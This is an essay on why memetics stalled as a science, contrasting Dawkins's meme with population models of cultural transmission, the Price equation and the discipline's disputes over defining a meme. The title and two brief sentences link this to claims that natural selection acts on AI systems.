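# Why memetics stalled, and what that implies for claims of natural selection among AI systems

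## Dawkins's meme and what natural selection requires

Memetics was an attempt, mainly between 1976 and 2005, to build a science of culture modelled on genetics. The zoologist Richard Dawkins (1976), in *Memes*, the closing chapter of the first edition of *The Selfish Gene*, proposed the name "meme" for a unit of culture that spreads when one person copies it from another. His examples included tunes, catch-phrases, clothes fashions and ways of making pots. Memeticists went on to treat culture as the outcome of natural selection among such units. The science did not catch on as the word did. The anthropologist Robert Aunger, in *What's the matter with memes?*, found no significant body of empirical research around the concept, apart from some limited work on birdsong.

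Gene-culture coevolution, a rival programme that began in the same decade, models genetic and cultural inheritance together. It grew into an approach that many evolutionary scientists accept, according to Radim Chvaja's comparison of it with memetics in *Why Did Memetics Fail?* (2020). The contrast matters again because writers on artificial intelligence have argued, from 2008 and more often since 2023, that natural selection also acts on AI systems.

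In all these debates, selection means change in a population's make-up that happens because variants with different traits leave different numbers of descendants. This definition does not require genes, and Dawkins introduced the meme to make that point.

### A second replicator

The first ten chapters of *The Selfish Gene* present natural selection as competition among genes, with bodies as the machines that carry them. In the eleventh, Dawkins asked what was so special about genes, and answered that they are replicators. A replicator is anything that gets copied and whose structure affects how many copies are made. A chain letter is a replicator because recipients copy it and its wording affects how many of them do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* separates a replicator's role in producing copies of itself from its role in influencing the survival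 of those copies through its effects on the world.

Dawkins saw DNA as the replicator that happens to prevail on Earth. He was willing to bet that all life anywhere evolves by the differential survival of replicating entities, and he thought human culture might already have produced a second kind of replicator.

Dawkins's best non-human example was the saddleback, a New Zealand bird. P. F. Jenkins had found about nine distinct songs on one island, with groups of neighbouring males sharing a song. By comparing fathers with sons, Jenkins showed that young males learned their songs from birds in nearby territories rather than inheriting them genetically. Now and then a male made a mistake in imitating a song, the altered version stayed stable for years, and younger males copied it accurately. Jenkins called such events cultural mutations. Saddleback songs are easier to study than most of human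 culture because an observer can tell the songs apart and count the singers.

Dawkins listed three qualities that make a replicator successful: longevity (how long a copy lasts), fecundity (how readily the replicator produces more copies), and copying fidelity (how much of its relevant structure survives each copying). He thought the longevity of any single copy was fairly unimportant. The tune of "Auld Lang Syne" in his own head would die with him, but he expected other copies to persist for centuries. Stiletto heels spread fast and soon disappear, whereas Jewish religious laws have lasted for thousands of years, which he attributed to written records.

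Dawkins admitted to being "on shaky ground" about copying fidelity. Throughout The Selfish Gene he had passed on the ideas of the biologist Robert Trivers, but he had changed their emphasis and blended them with his own. Memes seemed to mutate continuously and to mix, while genes are passed on whole or not at all. He offered two possible answers. The first was that ideas may only appear to blend, as skin colour does in the children of a black and a white parent. The genes behind skin colour remain discrete, but it seems to blend because many genes each have a small effect. The second was that where people hold different versions of an idea, such as Darwin's theory, one could define the meme as the part they all share.

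The second reply makes it impossible for any observation to show that copying fidelity is low. If every difference between versions falls outside the meme by definition, then fidelity is perfect by definition.

### From illustration to theory

In a note added to the 1989 second edition of *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins wrote that his designs on human culture had been "modest almost to vanishing point". He had wanted to make the case for replicators in general and to "cut the gene down to size", and he was not sure whether culture meets the conditions for a Darwinian process. He had used the meme to show that selection does not require DNA, not to propose a research program.

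The note is a later comment, however, and the 1976 text is more ambitious in places, so readers had some reason to take it for the outline of a new science. Dawkins complained there that his fellow Darwinians had failed to explain the differences between human cultures, and said that anyone who wants to understand the evolution of modern man must stop treating the gene as the only basis of evolution. He even imagined a "population memeticist" using sales figures from shoe shops.

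In *The misunderstanding of memes* (2012), the historian of psychology Jeremy Burman argues that Dawkins offered the meme as a metaphor to help explain an argument about evolution, and that later writers took it literally. Burman attributes much of this change to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who reprinted an edited version of Dawkins's text in their anthology *The Mind's I* (1981). In his view, the idea of an active meme that spreads itself from brain to brain came from that editing.

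This probably puts too much weight on the editing, because the literal reading was already in the 1976 chapter. There, memes leap from brain to brain, and Dawkins quoted with approval his colleague N. K. Humphrey, who held that memes are living structures "not just metaphorically but technically". Hofstadter and Dennett gave that reading a wider audience, and Dennett then developed it in his own work.

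In a 1990 essay, Dennett described a scholar as a library's way of making another library. *Memes: What Happens If You Say "Meme"*, a paper from a London School of Economics project on how facts travel, traces how the essay compares memes first to parasites in a nest, then to genes, and then to viruses that Dennett himself carries. By 1995 he was presenting evolution as an algorithm that produces design in any medium. The psychologist Susan Blackmore, who defends memetics, states the principle more generally in *Gene and Meme* (2018): whenever people or machines copy information with variation and selection, that information is a replicator and must evolve. She argues that critics of the analogy between memes and genes miss the point, because memes are replicators in their own right and need not work as genes do.

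Her principle is hard to deny, but selection is one of its premises, so anyone who applies it to tunes or religions still has to show that selection acts on them. In his 1989 note, Dawkins had left open whether it does, but later memeticists tended to assume so.

### Lewontin's weaker conditions

An older statement of what selection requires makes no use of replicators at all. The population geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

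- Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
- Differences in fitness: individuals that differ in these ways survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Heredity: a parent's contribution to future generations correlates with that of its offspring.

While all three conditions hold, the population will evolve. Lewontin did not specify a mechanism of inheritance, and he named culture as one that would suffice. He also did not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other.

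Heredity in this sense requires much less than exact copying. Offspring need only resemble their parents more than they resemble the rest of the population. Suppose that half the bread recipes in a town call for 8 grams of salt and half for 12, so the average is 10, and that tasters copy the saltier recipe three times as often. With perfect copying, the next set of recipes averages 11 grams. Now suppose that people copy badly, and each new recipe keeps on average only half of its source's distance from the old average. Copies of the 12-gram recipe then have about 11 grams and copies of the 8-gram recipe about 9, so the new average is 10.5. Selection still raises the average, but half as fast. The average stays at 10 only if copies bear no relation to their sources, in which case even a strong preference for salty bread has no effect on it.

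Aunger's account of replication requires that the source help to cause the copy, that the two be alike in the relevant respects, that the likeness derive from information in the source, and that both exist together for some time. A recipe that loses half its distinctive saltiness at each copying would easily meet Lewontin's conditions, but its copies would probably not be alike enough to meet Aunger's. Aunger himself concludes that an interesting Darwinian process does not need replication. In *Common misunderstandings of memes (and genes)*, the anthropologist Francisco Gil-White likewise argues that memes need not be like genes for Darwinian analysis to apply to culture.

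According to Chvaja, memeticists kept the stricter requirement because of the evolutionary biologist George C. Williams, whose case against group selection rested on the gene as the unit of selection. Dawkins adopted that argument, and memeticists took from it the belief that evolution requires discrete units. Gene-culture theorists started from mathematical models of social learning and did not share that belief.

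The stricter demand serves Dawkins's aim of explaining how complexity builds up over many generations. If a small improvement fades by half each time it is copied, later improvements have little to build on. Weak heredity may be enough for a population to change but too little for it to accumulate complicated adaptations, so evidence that a population is changing is not yet evidence that it can accumulate them.

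Lewontin also saw that such general conditions are easy to overuse. He wrote that biologists in 1970 had plenty of theory about selection among molecules, cells, populations and species, but almost no direct verification of it. He was surprised that they accepted the idea so widely.

### Three questions about a song

One of the exceptions Lewontin reported was a test-tube experiment. Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues supplied an enzyme with the building blocks of RNA and a single RNA molecule as a template, and the enzyme made copies. Occasional errors produced mutants, one of which resisted a chemical that slows the copying. With the chemical present, the original molecule doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0. At those rates, twenty minutes of unchecked growth would turn one original molecule into about thirty and one mutant into about a thousand. Without the chemical, both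 doubled every minute. The experimenters knew what they were counting and that mutants passed on their difference, and they could measure the rate of copying with and without the chemical that was supposed to favor the mutant.

A claim about selection in culture must specify the same three things: what the unit is, how accurately people copy it, and how to measure its fitness apart from its spread. "Auld Lang Syne" illustrates all three. Robert Burns wrote "For auld lang syne", yet almost everyone sings "For the sake of auld lang syne". In his 1989 notes, Dawkins proposed that selection favoured the extra words because the "s" and "k" of "sake" are easy to hear in a room full of voices, so a child who is unsure of the words hears them best and sings them the next time.

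The unit here could be the song, the refrain or the added phrase. Dawkins had the same difficulty with a symphony, which might be one meme or one per movement, phrase or bar. He settled for a unit of convenience, meaning any stretch distinctive enough for people to lift out and copy. Dennett's 1995 definition, which Blackmore quotes, picks out the smallest elements that replicate themselves reliably and abundantly. With both definitions, an analyst finds the unit by looking at what has already spread, so the claim that such units spread can hardly turn out false. A test needs a unit that the researcher fixes beforehand and a clear account of what that unit competes with. Genes have alleles, alternative versions that compete for the same place on a chromosome. Dawkins conceded that memes seem to have no equivalent and compete more loosely, for attention and airtime. The song is an unusually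 convenient case because a singer has to choose between two versions of one line.

Accurate copying matters because an advantage that does not reach the next copy cannot add up. Inaccurate copying can also produce a result that looks like selection. "For the sake of" is an ordinary English phrase, so children might sing it whichever version they hear. The longer line would then take over mainly because learners change the song, rather than through Dawkins's contest between louder and softer consonants. Counting the singers of each version at the end would not distinguish these explanations. Someone would have to teach the two versions to separate groups and record what each group sings afterwards.

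Fitness is the expected number of descendants or copies that a variant leaves, and a researcher has to measure it separately from the trait meant to explain it. A variant can leave more copies than expected by luck, as when the compiler of a popular songbook happens to have learned that version of a song. Change caused by chance in what people copy is called drift, and it can make a variant dominant even if the variant has no advantage.

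Dawkins's own measures in 1976 do not separate survival value from spread. He suggested gauging the survival value of a scientific idea by the number of references to it, that of a tune by the number of people whistling it in the street, and that of a shoe by its sales. All three measure spread, so using survival value to explain spread is circular. *Memes* compares the result to a celebrity who is famous for being well known. Dawkins's account of religion has a similar weakness. He attributes the success of the idea of God to its great psychological appeal, but he gives no measure of that appeal, only plausible reasons why people might feel it.

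The explanation of the song is better, because one can measure how well a consonant carries across a room without knowing which version won. But a single success can have more than one explanation. Dawkins also mentions "Rule, Britannia!", in which people often sing "Britannia rules the waves" where the poet wrote "rule". The altered line hisses more, but it is also easier to understand, and its spread doesn't show which property helped. Dawkins proposed testing this by introducing a hissing variant at very low frequency, perhaps by getting a few people to sing "God saves our gracious Queen", and watching whether it spreads. A fair test would also include variants that do not hiss, since some of those will spread by chance too.

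## Population models of cultural transmission, 1973 to 1985

In 1973, three years before Dawkins named the meme, the Stanford geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman published the first mathematical models of cultural inheritance. They were responding to public claims that genes determine intelligence, according to *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, 2024), a history that Feldman co-wrote. Many geneticists objected that estimates of heritability, the share of differences between people explained by genetic differences, also included the effects of environment and culture. Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman set out to model the cultural effects.

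In *Models for cultural inheritance. I. Group mean and within group variation*, Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman (1973) modeled a trait that children learn partly from one parent and partly from the rest of the group. They tracked the trait's average and variation over the generations, and showed that the amount of variation depends on the balance between the two influences. A second paper that year added genes. Its main result, according to the retrospective *Cultural versus biological inheritance*, was that a trait can look highly heritable even when children learn it from their parents and genes play no part. For example, if parents who read a lot raise children who read a lot, the resemblance alone cannot show whether genes or example produced it.

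Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman's 1981 book, *Cultural Transmission and Evolution*, defined culture broadly, as "traits that are learned by any process of nongenetic transmission" (quoted in *Historicizing the liberal antiracism of Cultural Evolution*). A trait could be a yes-or-no matter, such as church membership, or a quantity, such as hours spent reading. The book covers the two cases in separate chapters, and the chapter on quantities opens with the history of "blending" inheritance. Blending had made Dawkins doubt whether people copy memes accurately enough for selection, but Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman treated it as one more pattern of transmission and wrote equations for it.

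### Who learns from whom

Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman distinguished three pathways. Transmission is vertical when children learn from their parents, horizontal when people learn from their peers, and oblique when the young learn from older people other than their parents, such as teachers.

The transmission pathways affect how fast a culture changes. Tamariz, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents*, summarise the expected effects. Vertical transmission keeps beliefs stable within families. Oblique transmission can slow or speed change. It often produces uniformity and a lasting tradition when a whole community presses the same view on its young, but a culture can change quickly when one teacher or celebrity influences many people, because the next such figure may teach something different.

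The modeller quantifies a pathway by estimating how likely a learner is to acquire the trait from each possible set of teachers. Vertical transmission involves four kinds of couple: both parents have the trait, only the father has it, only the mother has it, or neither does. The proportion of children with the trait in each group is a transmission coefficient, which researchers can estimate by counting families in a survey.

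Suppose the coefficients are 0.9 when both parents have the trait, 0.5 when one does and 0.1 when neither does. If 20% of adults have the trait and couples form at random, 26% of their children will have it. If 80% of adults have it, 74% of their children will. Over further generations, both populations steadily approach 50%, because children do not always take after their parents. Neither having the trait nor lacking it carries any advantage, and parents with the trait have no more children than anyone else. A memeticist who saw only the rise from 20% might well have mistaken it for selection.

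### The Stanford survey

In 1982 the two geneticists and their colleagues tried to measure transmission directly. They gave biology undergraduates at Stanford 38 questions about religion, politics, entertainment, sports, beliefs and habits. Most were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the student attended church or believed in UFOs. Each student asked both parents and two friends, one male and one female, to fill in the same survey. The team estimated vertical transmission from the 203 students whose parents both replied, and horizontal transmission from the 98 students whose two friends both replied.

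Students resembled their parents most in religion, where the average correlation was 0.57 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Politics came next at 0.32, followed by entertainment, sports, beliefs and habits. Correlations with friends were mostly lower, between 0.05 and 0.20, though for sports and beliefs they were slightly higher than those with parents. *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* notes that the parents' influences were mostly additive, so two parents with the same trait had about twice the effect of one. Cavalli-Sforza, Feldman and colleagues (1982), in *Theory and Observation in Cultural Transmission*, concluded that the family mostly determines religion and politics, and that this makes both very stable and preserves differences within and between groups.

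The correlations do not establish that conclusion. Parents give their children genes as well as advice, so genetic inheritance can be mistaken for cultural transmission, the reverse of the confusion that the 1973 models exposed in studies of heritability. Parents and children also live in the same surroundings, which could make them alike. Friends may resemble each other because similar people become friends. The 1982 analysis also did not separate the influence of parents from that of friends, so some of the resemblance may count towards both. McElreath and Strimling, in *When Natural Selection Favors Imitation of Parents*, call the evidence that parents serve as cultural models ambiguous.

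Tamariz and her colleagues ran an updated version of the survey at the University of Western Australia between 2020 and 2023. They dealt with one of these problems by estimating the influences of parents and friends together, so that each estimate allowed for the other. The analysis covered 582 students with at least one parent and one friend in the data. For religiosity, the effect of parents was 0.52 and that of friends 0.27, in standardised units. For politics, the effects were 0.31 and 0.30. The Australian results support the family's leading role in religion but not in politics. Students also resembled their grandparents in religiosity, but almost entirely through their parents, as one would expect if each generation passes its religion to the next.

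The Australian team also calculated coefficients of the kind Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman had proposed, with parents and friends in place of fathers and mothers. Here are the results for environmentalism, meaning an above-average score on green attitudes and habits:

| Who is environmentalist | Students in this group | Environmentalist students | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents and friends | 156 | 111 | 0.71 |
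| Parents only | 119 | 61 | 0.51 |
| Friends only | 122 | 66 | 0.54 |
| Neither | 185 | 71 | 0.38 |

In the last row, 38% of students with neither environmentalist parents nor environmentalist friends became environmentalists themselves, so much lies outside the model. Environmentalist parents alone raise that proportion by 13 percentage points, and environmentalist friends alone raise it by 16. Together they raise it by 33, which is close to the sum.

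This kind of resemblance also depends on how varied the population is. If everyone in a town had the same religion, students would resemble their own mothers no more than anyone else's, and the correlation would vanish even if every mother taught her children faithfully. The surveys also don't measure fitness, because neither team counted how many people had learned from each respondent. They are evidence about how reliably traits pass between people, and much less about which traits spread.

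Later fieldwork covered skills as well as opinions. In 1986 the anthropologist Barry Hewlett and Cavalli-Sforza published a study of how children acquire subsistence skills among the Aka, foragers in the Central African Republic. They estimated that vertical transmission was extremely important, and Fogarty and colleagues report that other studies later replicated and refined the finding.

### Boyd and Richerson's forces

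In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the human ecologist Peter Richerson added psychology to these models. They borrowed methods from population biology, but they were interested in how people choose what to learn. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, they kept their models simple because a model that nobody understands would not help people understand the world.

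They treated several causes of cultural change as separate forces, three of which matter most here:

- Guided variation: people learn something, improve it by their own trial and error, and pass on the improved version.
- Biased transmission: people compare the variants around them and prefer some to others, because of their content, how common they are or who displays them.
- Natural selection: people with some variants live longer, or are more likely to become parents or teachers, so others have more chances to learn from them.

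For example, if a baker learns a recipe, finds it bland and adds salt, that is guided variation. If a baker tastes two neighbours' loaves and copies the saltier one, that is biased transmission. If bakers with bland recipes go out of business before they can train apprentices, that is natural selection. All three make a town's bread saltier, but guided variation works even if every baker starts with the same recipe, whereas the other two need recipes that already differ.

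Writers use the term "selection" differently. Biased transmission counts as selection in the broad sense because preferred variants leave more copies. *Model 3*, from an online tutorial by the psychologist Alex Mesoudi, also calls it "cultural selection". Boyd and Richerson kept "natural selection" for what happens to the people who carry the variants. The distinction is useful because the two can conflict. For example, drinking and driving may appeal to imitators, but it also kills some of the people they might have imitated.

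### Two formulas for biased learning

Content bias is a preference for a variant because of what it is. If p is the share of the population that has variant A, the share in the next generation is

p′ = p + Bp(1 − p)

where B is the strength of the preference, from 0 to 1. To see where the formula comes from, let every learner consult two people picked at random. If both have the same variant, the learner adopts it. The chance that one has A and the other does not is 2p(1 − p). Without bias, half of these learners would choose A. With bias, an extra B/2 of them do, and multiplying the two quantities gives Bp(1 − p).

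The bias affects only learners who meet both variants, so A spreads slowly when it is rare, fastest when half the population has it, and slowly again when almost everyone does. With B at 0.2, A gains about 0.2 percentage points in a generation from a start of 1%, but 5 points from a start of 50%. The formula predicts an S-shaped curve that ends with everyone holding A. The curve is weak evidence about who taught whom, because a trait can spread along the same kind of curve when people learn only from their parents. *Chapter 6 Vertical and horizontal transmission*, from an online textbook, shows this in a simulation of 10,000 people with a small preference for one trait.

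Conformity is a preference for a variant because it is common. It requires more than copying someone at random. If 70% of people have A, a random copier adopts it with a probability of exactly 70%, while a conformist adopts it with a higher probability. Boyd and Richerson's formula is

p′ = p + Dp(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where D is the strength of conformity. *Model 5*, from the same tutorial as Model 3, derives it from learners who each observe three people. If two of the three have A, an unbiased learner adopts A with probability 2/3, and a conformist with probability 2/3 + D/3. If only one has A, the probability falls from 1/3 to 1/3 − D/3. The boost applies to groups with two holders of A and the penalty to groups with one. When A is in the majority, groups with two holders are more frequent, so the boost outweighs the penalty. The factor (2p − 1) expresses this, since it is positive when p is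 above one half and negative when it is below.

With full conformity (D = 1), a variant at 70% rises to 78.4% in a generation and one at 30% falls to 21.6%. A population split exactly in half would stay there, but any small chance deviation would grow. The model therefore predicts differences between groups. If ten isolated villages all start at 50%, conformity makes each village uniform, but different villages settle on different variants. Their combined average may stay near 50% throughout, as it would if people copied at random, so an observer who looked only at the average would miss the effect.

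The formulas also imply that conformity cannot spread a new idea, since new ideas start out rare. If one simply adds the two effects, a rare variant can increase only if B is larger than D. With B at 0.1 and D at 0.3, the more attractive variant dies out if it starts with less than a third of the population and takes over if it starts with more. Success then depends on how common a variant is at the start as well as on how appealing it is, so it is unsafe to infer appeal from success, as Dawkins did with the idea of God.

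Researchers have since found limits to the conformity formula. *Conformity in mate choice* points out that it covers only a small fraction of the possible S-shaped responses. Learners who see three people cannot reliably tell a 55% majority from a minority, but in some experiments learners respond sharply to majorities that small. *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures* raises a more basic difficulty. A record of how common each variant was over time is not enough to show conformity, so researchers also need evidence of how individuals choose.

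### Genes and culture in one model

The second 1973 paper had already included both genes and learning. *Cultural and Biological Evolutionary Processes, Selection for a Trait under Complex Transmission* (Feldman and Cavalli-Sforza, 1976) added selection. In its model, everyone is born "unskilled", and some people become "skilled" by learning before adulthood. If genes affect how easily a person learns the skill, and the skill helps people survive, then its spread changes which genes become more common. More people who learn easily survive, which helps the skill spread further.

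This two-way influence is the "coevolution" in gene-culture coevolution. The spread of farming, for example, was a large-scale cultural change with important genetic consequences. Languages offer a different kind of test. If children learn their language mainly from their mothers, the map of languages should match the map of genes inherited through the female line more closely than the maps of other genes. Fogarty and colleagues describe a recent analysis that finds such a match mainly where couples live with or near the woman's family.

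To explain why people have a capacity for culture at all, Boyd and Richerson treated it as an adaptation and asked when learning from others would help the learner. According to Chvaja, this gave their programme hypotheses to test, while most memeticists stressed memes that spread despite harming their carriers.

### The Price equation

A single equation can describe change by any of these routes. George Price, an American chemist and science journalist who turned to evolutionary theory in London, published it in 1970 and later extended it beyond genetics. For culture, it compares a set of people with the people who learned from them:

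Δz̄ = Cov(w/w̄, z) + E[(w/w̄)(z′ − z)]

Here z is a person's value for some trait. For a yes-or-no trait, z is 1 for people who have it and 0 for everyone else, so the average, z̄, is the share of people who have it, and Δz̄ is the change in that share. The number of learners who copied a person is w, and the average of w is w̄, so w/w̄ is the person's relative fitness. The average trait value among the learners who copied that person is z′.

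The first term on the right, the selection term, is the covariance between relative fitness and the trait. It is positive if learners copied people with high trait values more often than others, negative if they copied them less often, and zero if trait values and copying were uncorrelated. The second, the transmission term, is the average difference in the trait between learners and the people they copied, weighted by how many learners copied each person. It covers forgetting, misunderstanding and deliberate improvement.

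Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives the equation from these definitions alone. The learners' average is the average of z′, weighted by how many learners each person had. Since z′ is the original value z plus any change in copying, subtracting the original population's average from the learners' average leaves two terms. The weighted average of the change is the transmission term, and the weighted average of z minus its ordinary average is the covariance.

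Suppose that 40 people out of 100 have a trait. Learners copy each of them 1.5 times on average and copy everyone else once, and 10% of the copies of the trait get lost on the way:

| | People | Copies per person | Copies made | Copies that still have the trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have the trait | 40 | 1.5 | 60 | 54 |
| Lack the trait | 60 | 1.0 | 60 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 1.2 | 120 | 54 |

Before any losses, 60 of the 120 copies come from people with the trait, so selection has raised its share from 40% to 50%, and the first term is +0.10. Six of the 60 copies then lose the trait, leaving 54 out of 120, or 45%, so the second term is −0.05. The overall change is +0.05. If 20% of the 60 copies had lost the trait, the losses would have cancelled the effect of selection in this generation, and an observer who compared only the shares before and after would have seen no change.

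Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, uses simulations to show that the total change in a population can be misleading. He tracked the unpredictability of songs over 20 generations in populations of 1,000 singers, where each newcomer learned from five older singers. In one population, newcomers preferred teachers with simple, predictable songs. In another, they chose teachers at random but forgot details and replaced them with more predictable ones. In a third, they preferred teachers with elaborate songs but simplified what they learned even more than the second population did. Songs became simpler in all three populations, and the graphs look almost identical. Selection explains the change in the first population, was absent from the second and worked against the change in the third.

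Biologists can usually ignore this problem because DNA copying is accurate and mutations are not biased towards what is useful. The transmission term is therefore normally close to zero, and steady change in one direction implies selection. Nettle argues that researchers cannot assume this for culture, because people tend to alter what they learn in consistent ways. Much of the evidence for memes consisted of ideas that had become common and seemed well suited to human minds, and this evidence fits all three of his populations equally well.

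### What the models leave open

None of these calculations requires a theory of how the brain stores a trait. The Stanford team needed to know whether people attended church and whether their parents did. The transmission coefficient for churchgoing would be the same even if two churchgoers held different beliefs or remembered the same creed differently. Researchers need a way to sort or score people that gives consistent results, and some knowledge of who learned from whom.

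The survey researchers chose their traits before they collected any answers, so a trait counted whether or not it was successful, whereas a meme had to be successful under Dennett's definition. But the categories were the researchers' own. A question about church attendance measures only attendance, so if the meaning of attending changes from one generation to the next, a stable frequency can hide a large change in belief. Critics later objected that people rarely hold or copy ideas as discrete units, and Henrich and Boyd (2002) answered them with further models.

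The Price equation has a different limitation, which is that it is an identity, true of any data by definition. Matthijs van Veelen and his colleagues compared it to a footballer's remark that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs exactly that information, and that the equation's value lies in defining selection for every case, which no particular model can do. Both points seem right. The definition is useful because Nettle's three populations look alike without it, but it can't be used on its own to work out which population one is looking at. For that, a researcher has to record who copied whom and what changed, whether the copies are songs or AI models.

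Even a full record includes the effects of chance. If the 120 learners in the example had picked their teachers at random, people with the trait would have been copied about 48 times on average, but occasionally 60 or more. A covariance calculated from what actually happened therefore mixes selection with drift. Gardner's remedy is to use expected fitness, the average over everything that might have happened. No one can observe that directly, so researchers have to estimate it from repeated trials or a model.

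Forecasts require assumptions of the same kind. If learners keep copying people with the trait 1.5 times as often, and 10% of copies keep going wrong, the trait in the example will level off at 70% of the population. If more than a third of copies go wrong, it will disappear. Both forecasts assume constant rates, and the Price equation gives no reason to expect that. For instance, if the trait attracted imitators only because it was unusual, its advantage would shrink as it spread, and it would level off below 70%.

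## Memetics as a discipline, 1996 to 2005

As *Betwixt the Popular and Academic* (Jesiek, 2003) points out, memetics reached general readers well before it reached universities, an unusual way for a field to grow. Few writers took up Dawkins's idea in the 1980s. By 1993 enthusiasts had an internet newsgroup, alt.memetics, and the technology magazine *Wired* soon began to run articles about memes. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Dennett considered whether there could be a science of memetics. The next year, two authors without academic posts declared that this science had begun.

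Richard Brodie, the main programmer of the first version of Microsoft Word, self-published *Virus of the Mind*. Its subtitle was *The New Science of the Meme*, but he told readers that it was not a scientific text. He had already written a self-help book, and he promised that understanding memes would improve people's lives. He also used the theory to sell the book, opening it with a warning that it contained a live mind virus. Brodie defined a meme as a unit of information in a mind that influences events so that more copies of it appear in other minds. Like Dennett's definition, his excludes ideas that nobody copies.

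Aaron Lynch, a former engineering physicist at Fermilab, wrote *Thought Contagion* with money from a private sponsor. He treated memetics partly as an epidemiology of ideas, and asked how ideas acquire people instead of how people acquire ideas. The book covers subjects from family life and cults to health beliefs and gun control, often in only a few paragraphs each, and relies mostly on anecdotes. Lynch left the mathematics out of the book to suit the trade market and published that material in a new academic journal in 1998.

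The Journal of Memetics – Evolutionary Models of Information Transmission, a peer-reviewed online publication, first appeared in 1997. Expectations for memetics were high. Blackmore wrote in The Skeptic (1997) that without evolution by memetic selection "nothing in the world of the mind makes much sense". Her book *The Meme Machine* (Oxford University Press, 1999) applied the theory to language, religion, the brain and the self.

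Supporters and critics met at a conference in Cambridge in 1999, and Aunger edited the resulting volume, *Darwinizing Culture: The Status of Memetics as a Science* (2000). Its contributors included Boyd and Richerson, and the anthropologist Maurice Bloch, who called his chapter "A Well-Disposed Social Anthropologist's Problems with Memes". Mark Jeffreys, an English professor who did not dismiss the field, thought that the meme metaphor still needed much work to be scientifically useful, according to Wilson Quarterly's *What's in a Meme?*

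### What counts as one meme

Memeticists agreed that memes are replicators and that people pass them on by social learning, mainly imitation. They did not agree on what a meme is or where to find one. Chvaja collects their answers, which fall into four groups:

- Neural states: Delius (1991) held that memes are meanings stored in the connections between brain cells. Two brains could store the same meme in different arrangements, much as a vinyl record and a CD can carry the same song. Aunger (2002) identified memes with the tendencies of certain neurons to fire.
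- Mental representations: Kate Distin (2005) placed memes in the mind and treated behaviour and objects as their effects.
- Behaviour and artefacts: William Benzon (1996) reversed this order. For him the pots, written words and songs are the memes, and the ideas and feelings behind them are the effects. Derek Gatherer (1998) also put memes outside the head, because researchers can count things there.
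- Anything imitated: Blackmore left the question of location open and counted whatever people can pass on by imitation.

An advertising jingle shows how much depends on the choice. Suppose that a town of 1,000 adults hears a jingle on the radio for a month, after which the advertiser drops it. A researcher counts the memes during the campaign and again a year later:

| Definition | What the researcher counts | During the campaign | A year later |
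|---|---|---|---|
| Neural state (Aunger) | Brains with the right firing tendencies | No method | No method |
| Mental representation (Distin) | People who remember the jingle | 600 | 500 |
| Behaviour (Gatherer) | Times people sing it in a week | 300 | 5 |
| Artefact (Benzon) | Recordings and printed copies | 40 | 60 |
| Anything imitated (Blackmore) | People who have ever learned to sing it from a singer | 250 | 260 |

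The meme has declined by a sixth if it is a memory, almost died out if it is a performance, and grown by half if it is a recording. Its fitness also depends on the definition. A tune that people hum at work may have many performances and few recordings, while a tune on a popular compilation may have many recordings and few performances.

Lynch added a condition about origins, which usefully separates what people learn from each other from what they find out for themselves. He counted a person's memory of an earthquake as a meme if they learned of it from the evening news, but not if they felt it themselves. The condition also means that an observer cannot recognise a meme without knowing how its owner acquired it.

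Gatherer objected to treating memes as things that move between minds. In *Why the thought contagion metaphor is retarding the progress of memetics* (1998), he argued that transmitting information is different from transmitting a belief. An atheist can learn a creed word for word without believing any of it, so counting copies of the creed would overstate the number of believers.

One defence is that memes do not need sharp boundaries. *Modelling meme units* compares them to the gene for blue eyes, which geneticists could study without listing the exact DNA involved, because they could distinguish its effects from those of rival genes. Blackmore similarly points out that Darwin worked out natural selection without knowing about genes.

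The history of genetics supports this defence up to a point. Gregor Mendel counted pea plants long before James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA in 1953. But he could sort his plants into clear classes, and he knew which plants he had crossed. As Chvaja observes, memeticists worked in the opposite direction. They knew that genes had a physical structure, generalised from genes to replicators and from replicators to memes, and then looked for the physical meme.

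Any of the countable definitions in the table could have supported research if investigators had chosen one and kept to it. Students' answers to questions about church and politics had been enough for the Stanford survey of 1982. Memeticists instead put much of their effort into arguing over which definition was correct. Jesiek reports that Bruce Edmonds, an editor of the journal, suspected these disputes were really about who would lead the field and who belonged to it.

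### Blackmore's account of the large brain

Blackmore's explanation of the size of the human brain, which she calls memetic driving, was among the most ambitious uses of the theory. Biologists find the human brain hard to explain because it is so large and takes so much energy to run. Her explanation has four steps:

1. Some of our ancestors became able to imitate, so memes began to compete for people's attention and memory.
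2. Some memes spread widely. Many were useful, such as new skills, but others were useless or even harmful.
3. People who were good at copying the most successful memes gained status and survived better, and others preferred them as mates.
4. Their children inherited the genes that made them good imitators. Imitation takes a large brain, so brains grew.

Better imitators made more memes possible, and the process could repeat. Sexual selection may have accelerated it. If people prefer mates who imitate well, their children tend to inherit both the ability and the preference, so selection for one also favours the other. Blackmore's most distinctive claim is that the memes need not have helped anyone survive. If songs or rituals were fashionable, genes for copying them would have spread.

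The weak point is the phrase "most successful memes". In this account, memes count as successful only because many people imitated them, so their success cannot also explain why people imitated them. Status raises a similar problem, since people gain it by copying successful memes, but a meme may be successful because high-status people have it. To avoid this circularity, someone would need to measure what made a meme easy or attractive to copy without looking at how far it spread. An experimenter could do this today by showing volunteers unfamiliar gestures or tunes and recording which they imitate, but the results would apply to modern brains, not to those of the ancestors whose evolution Blackmore wants to explain.

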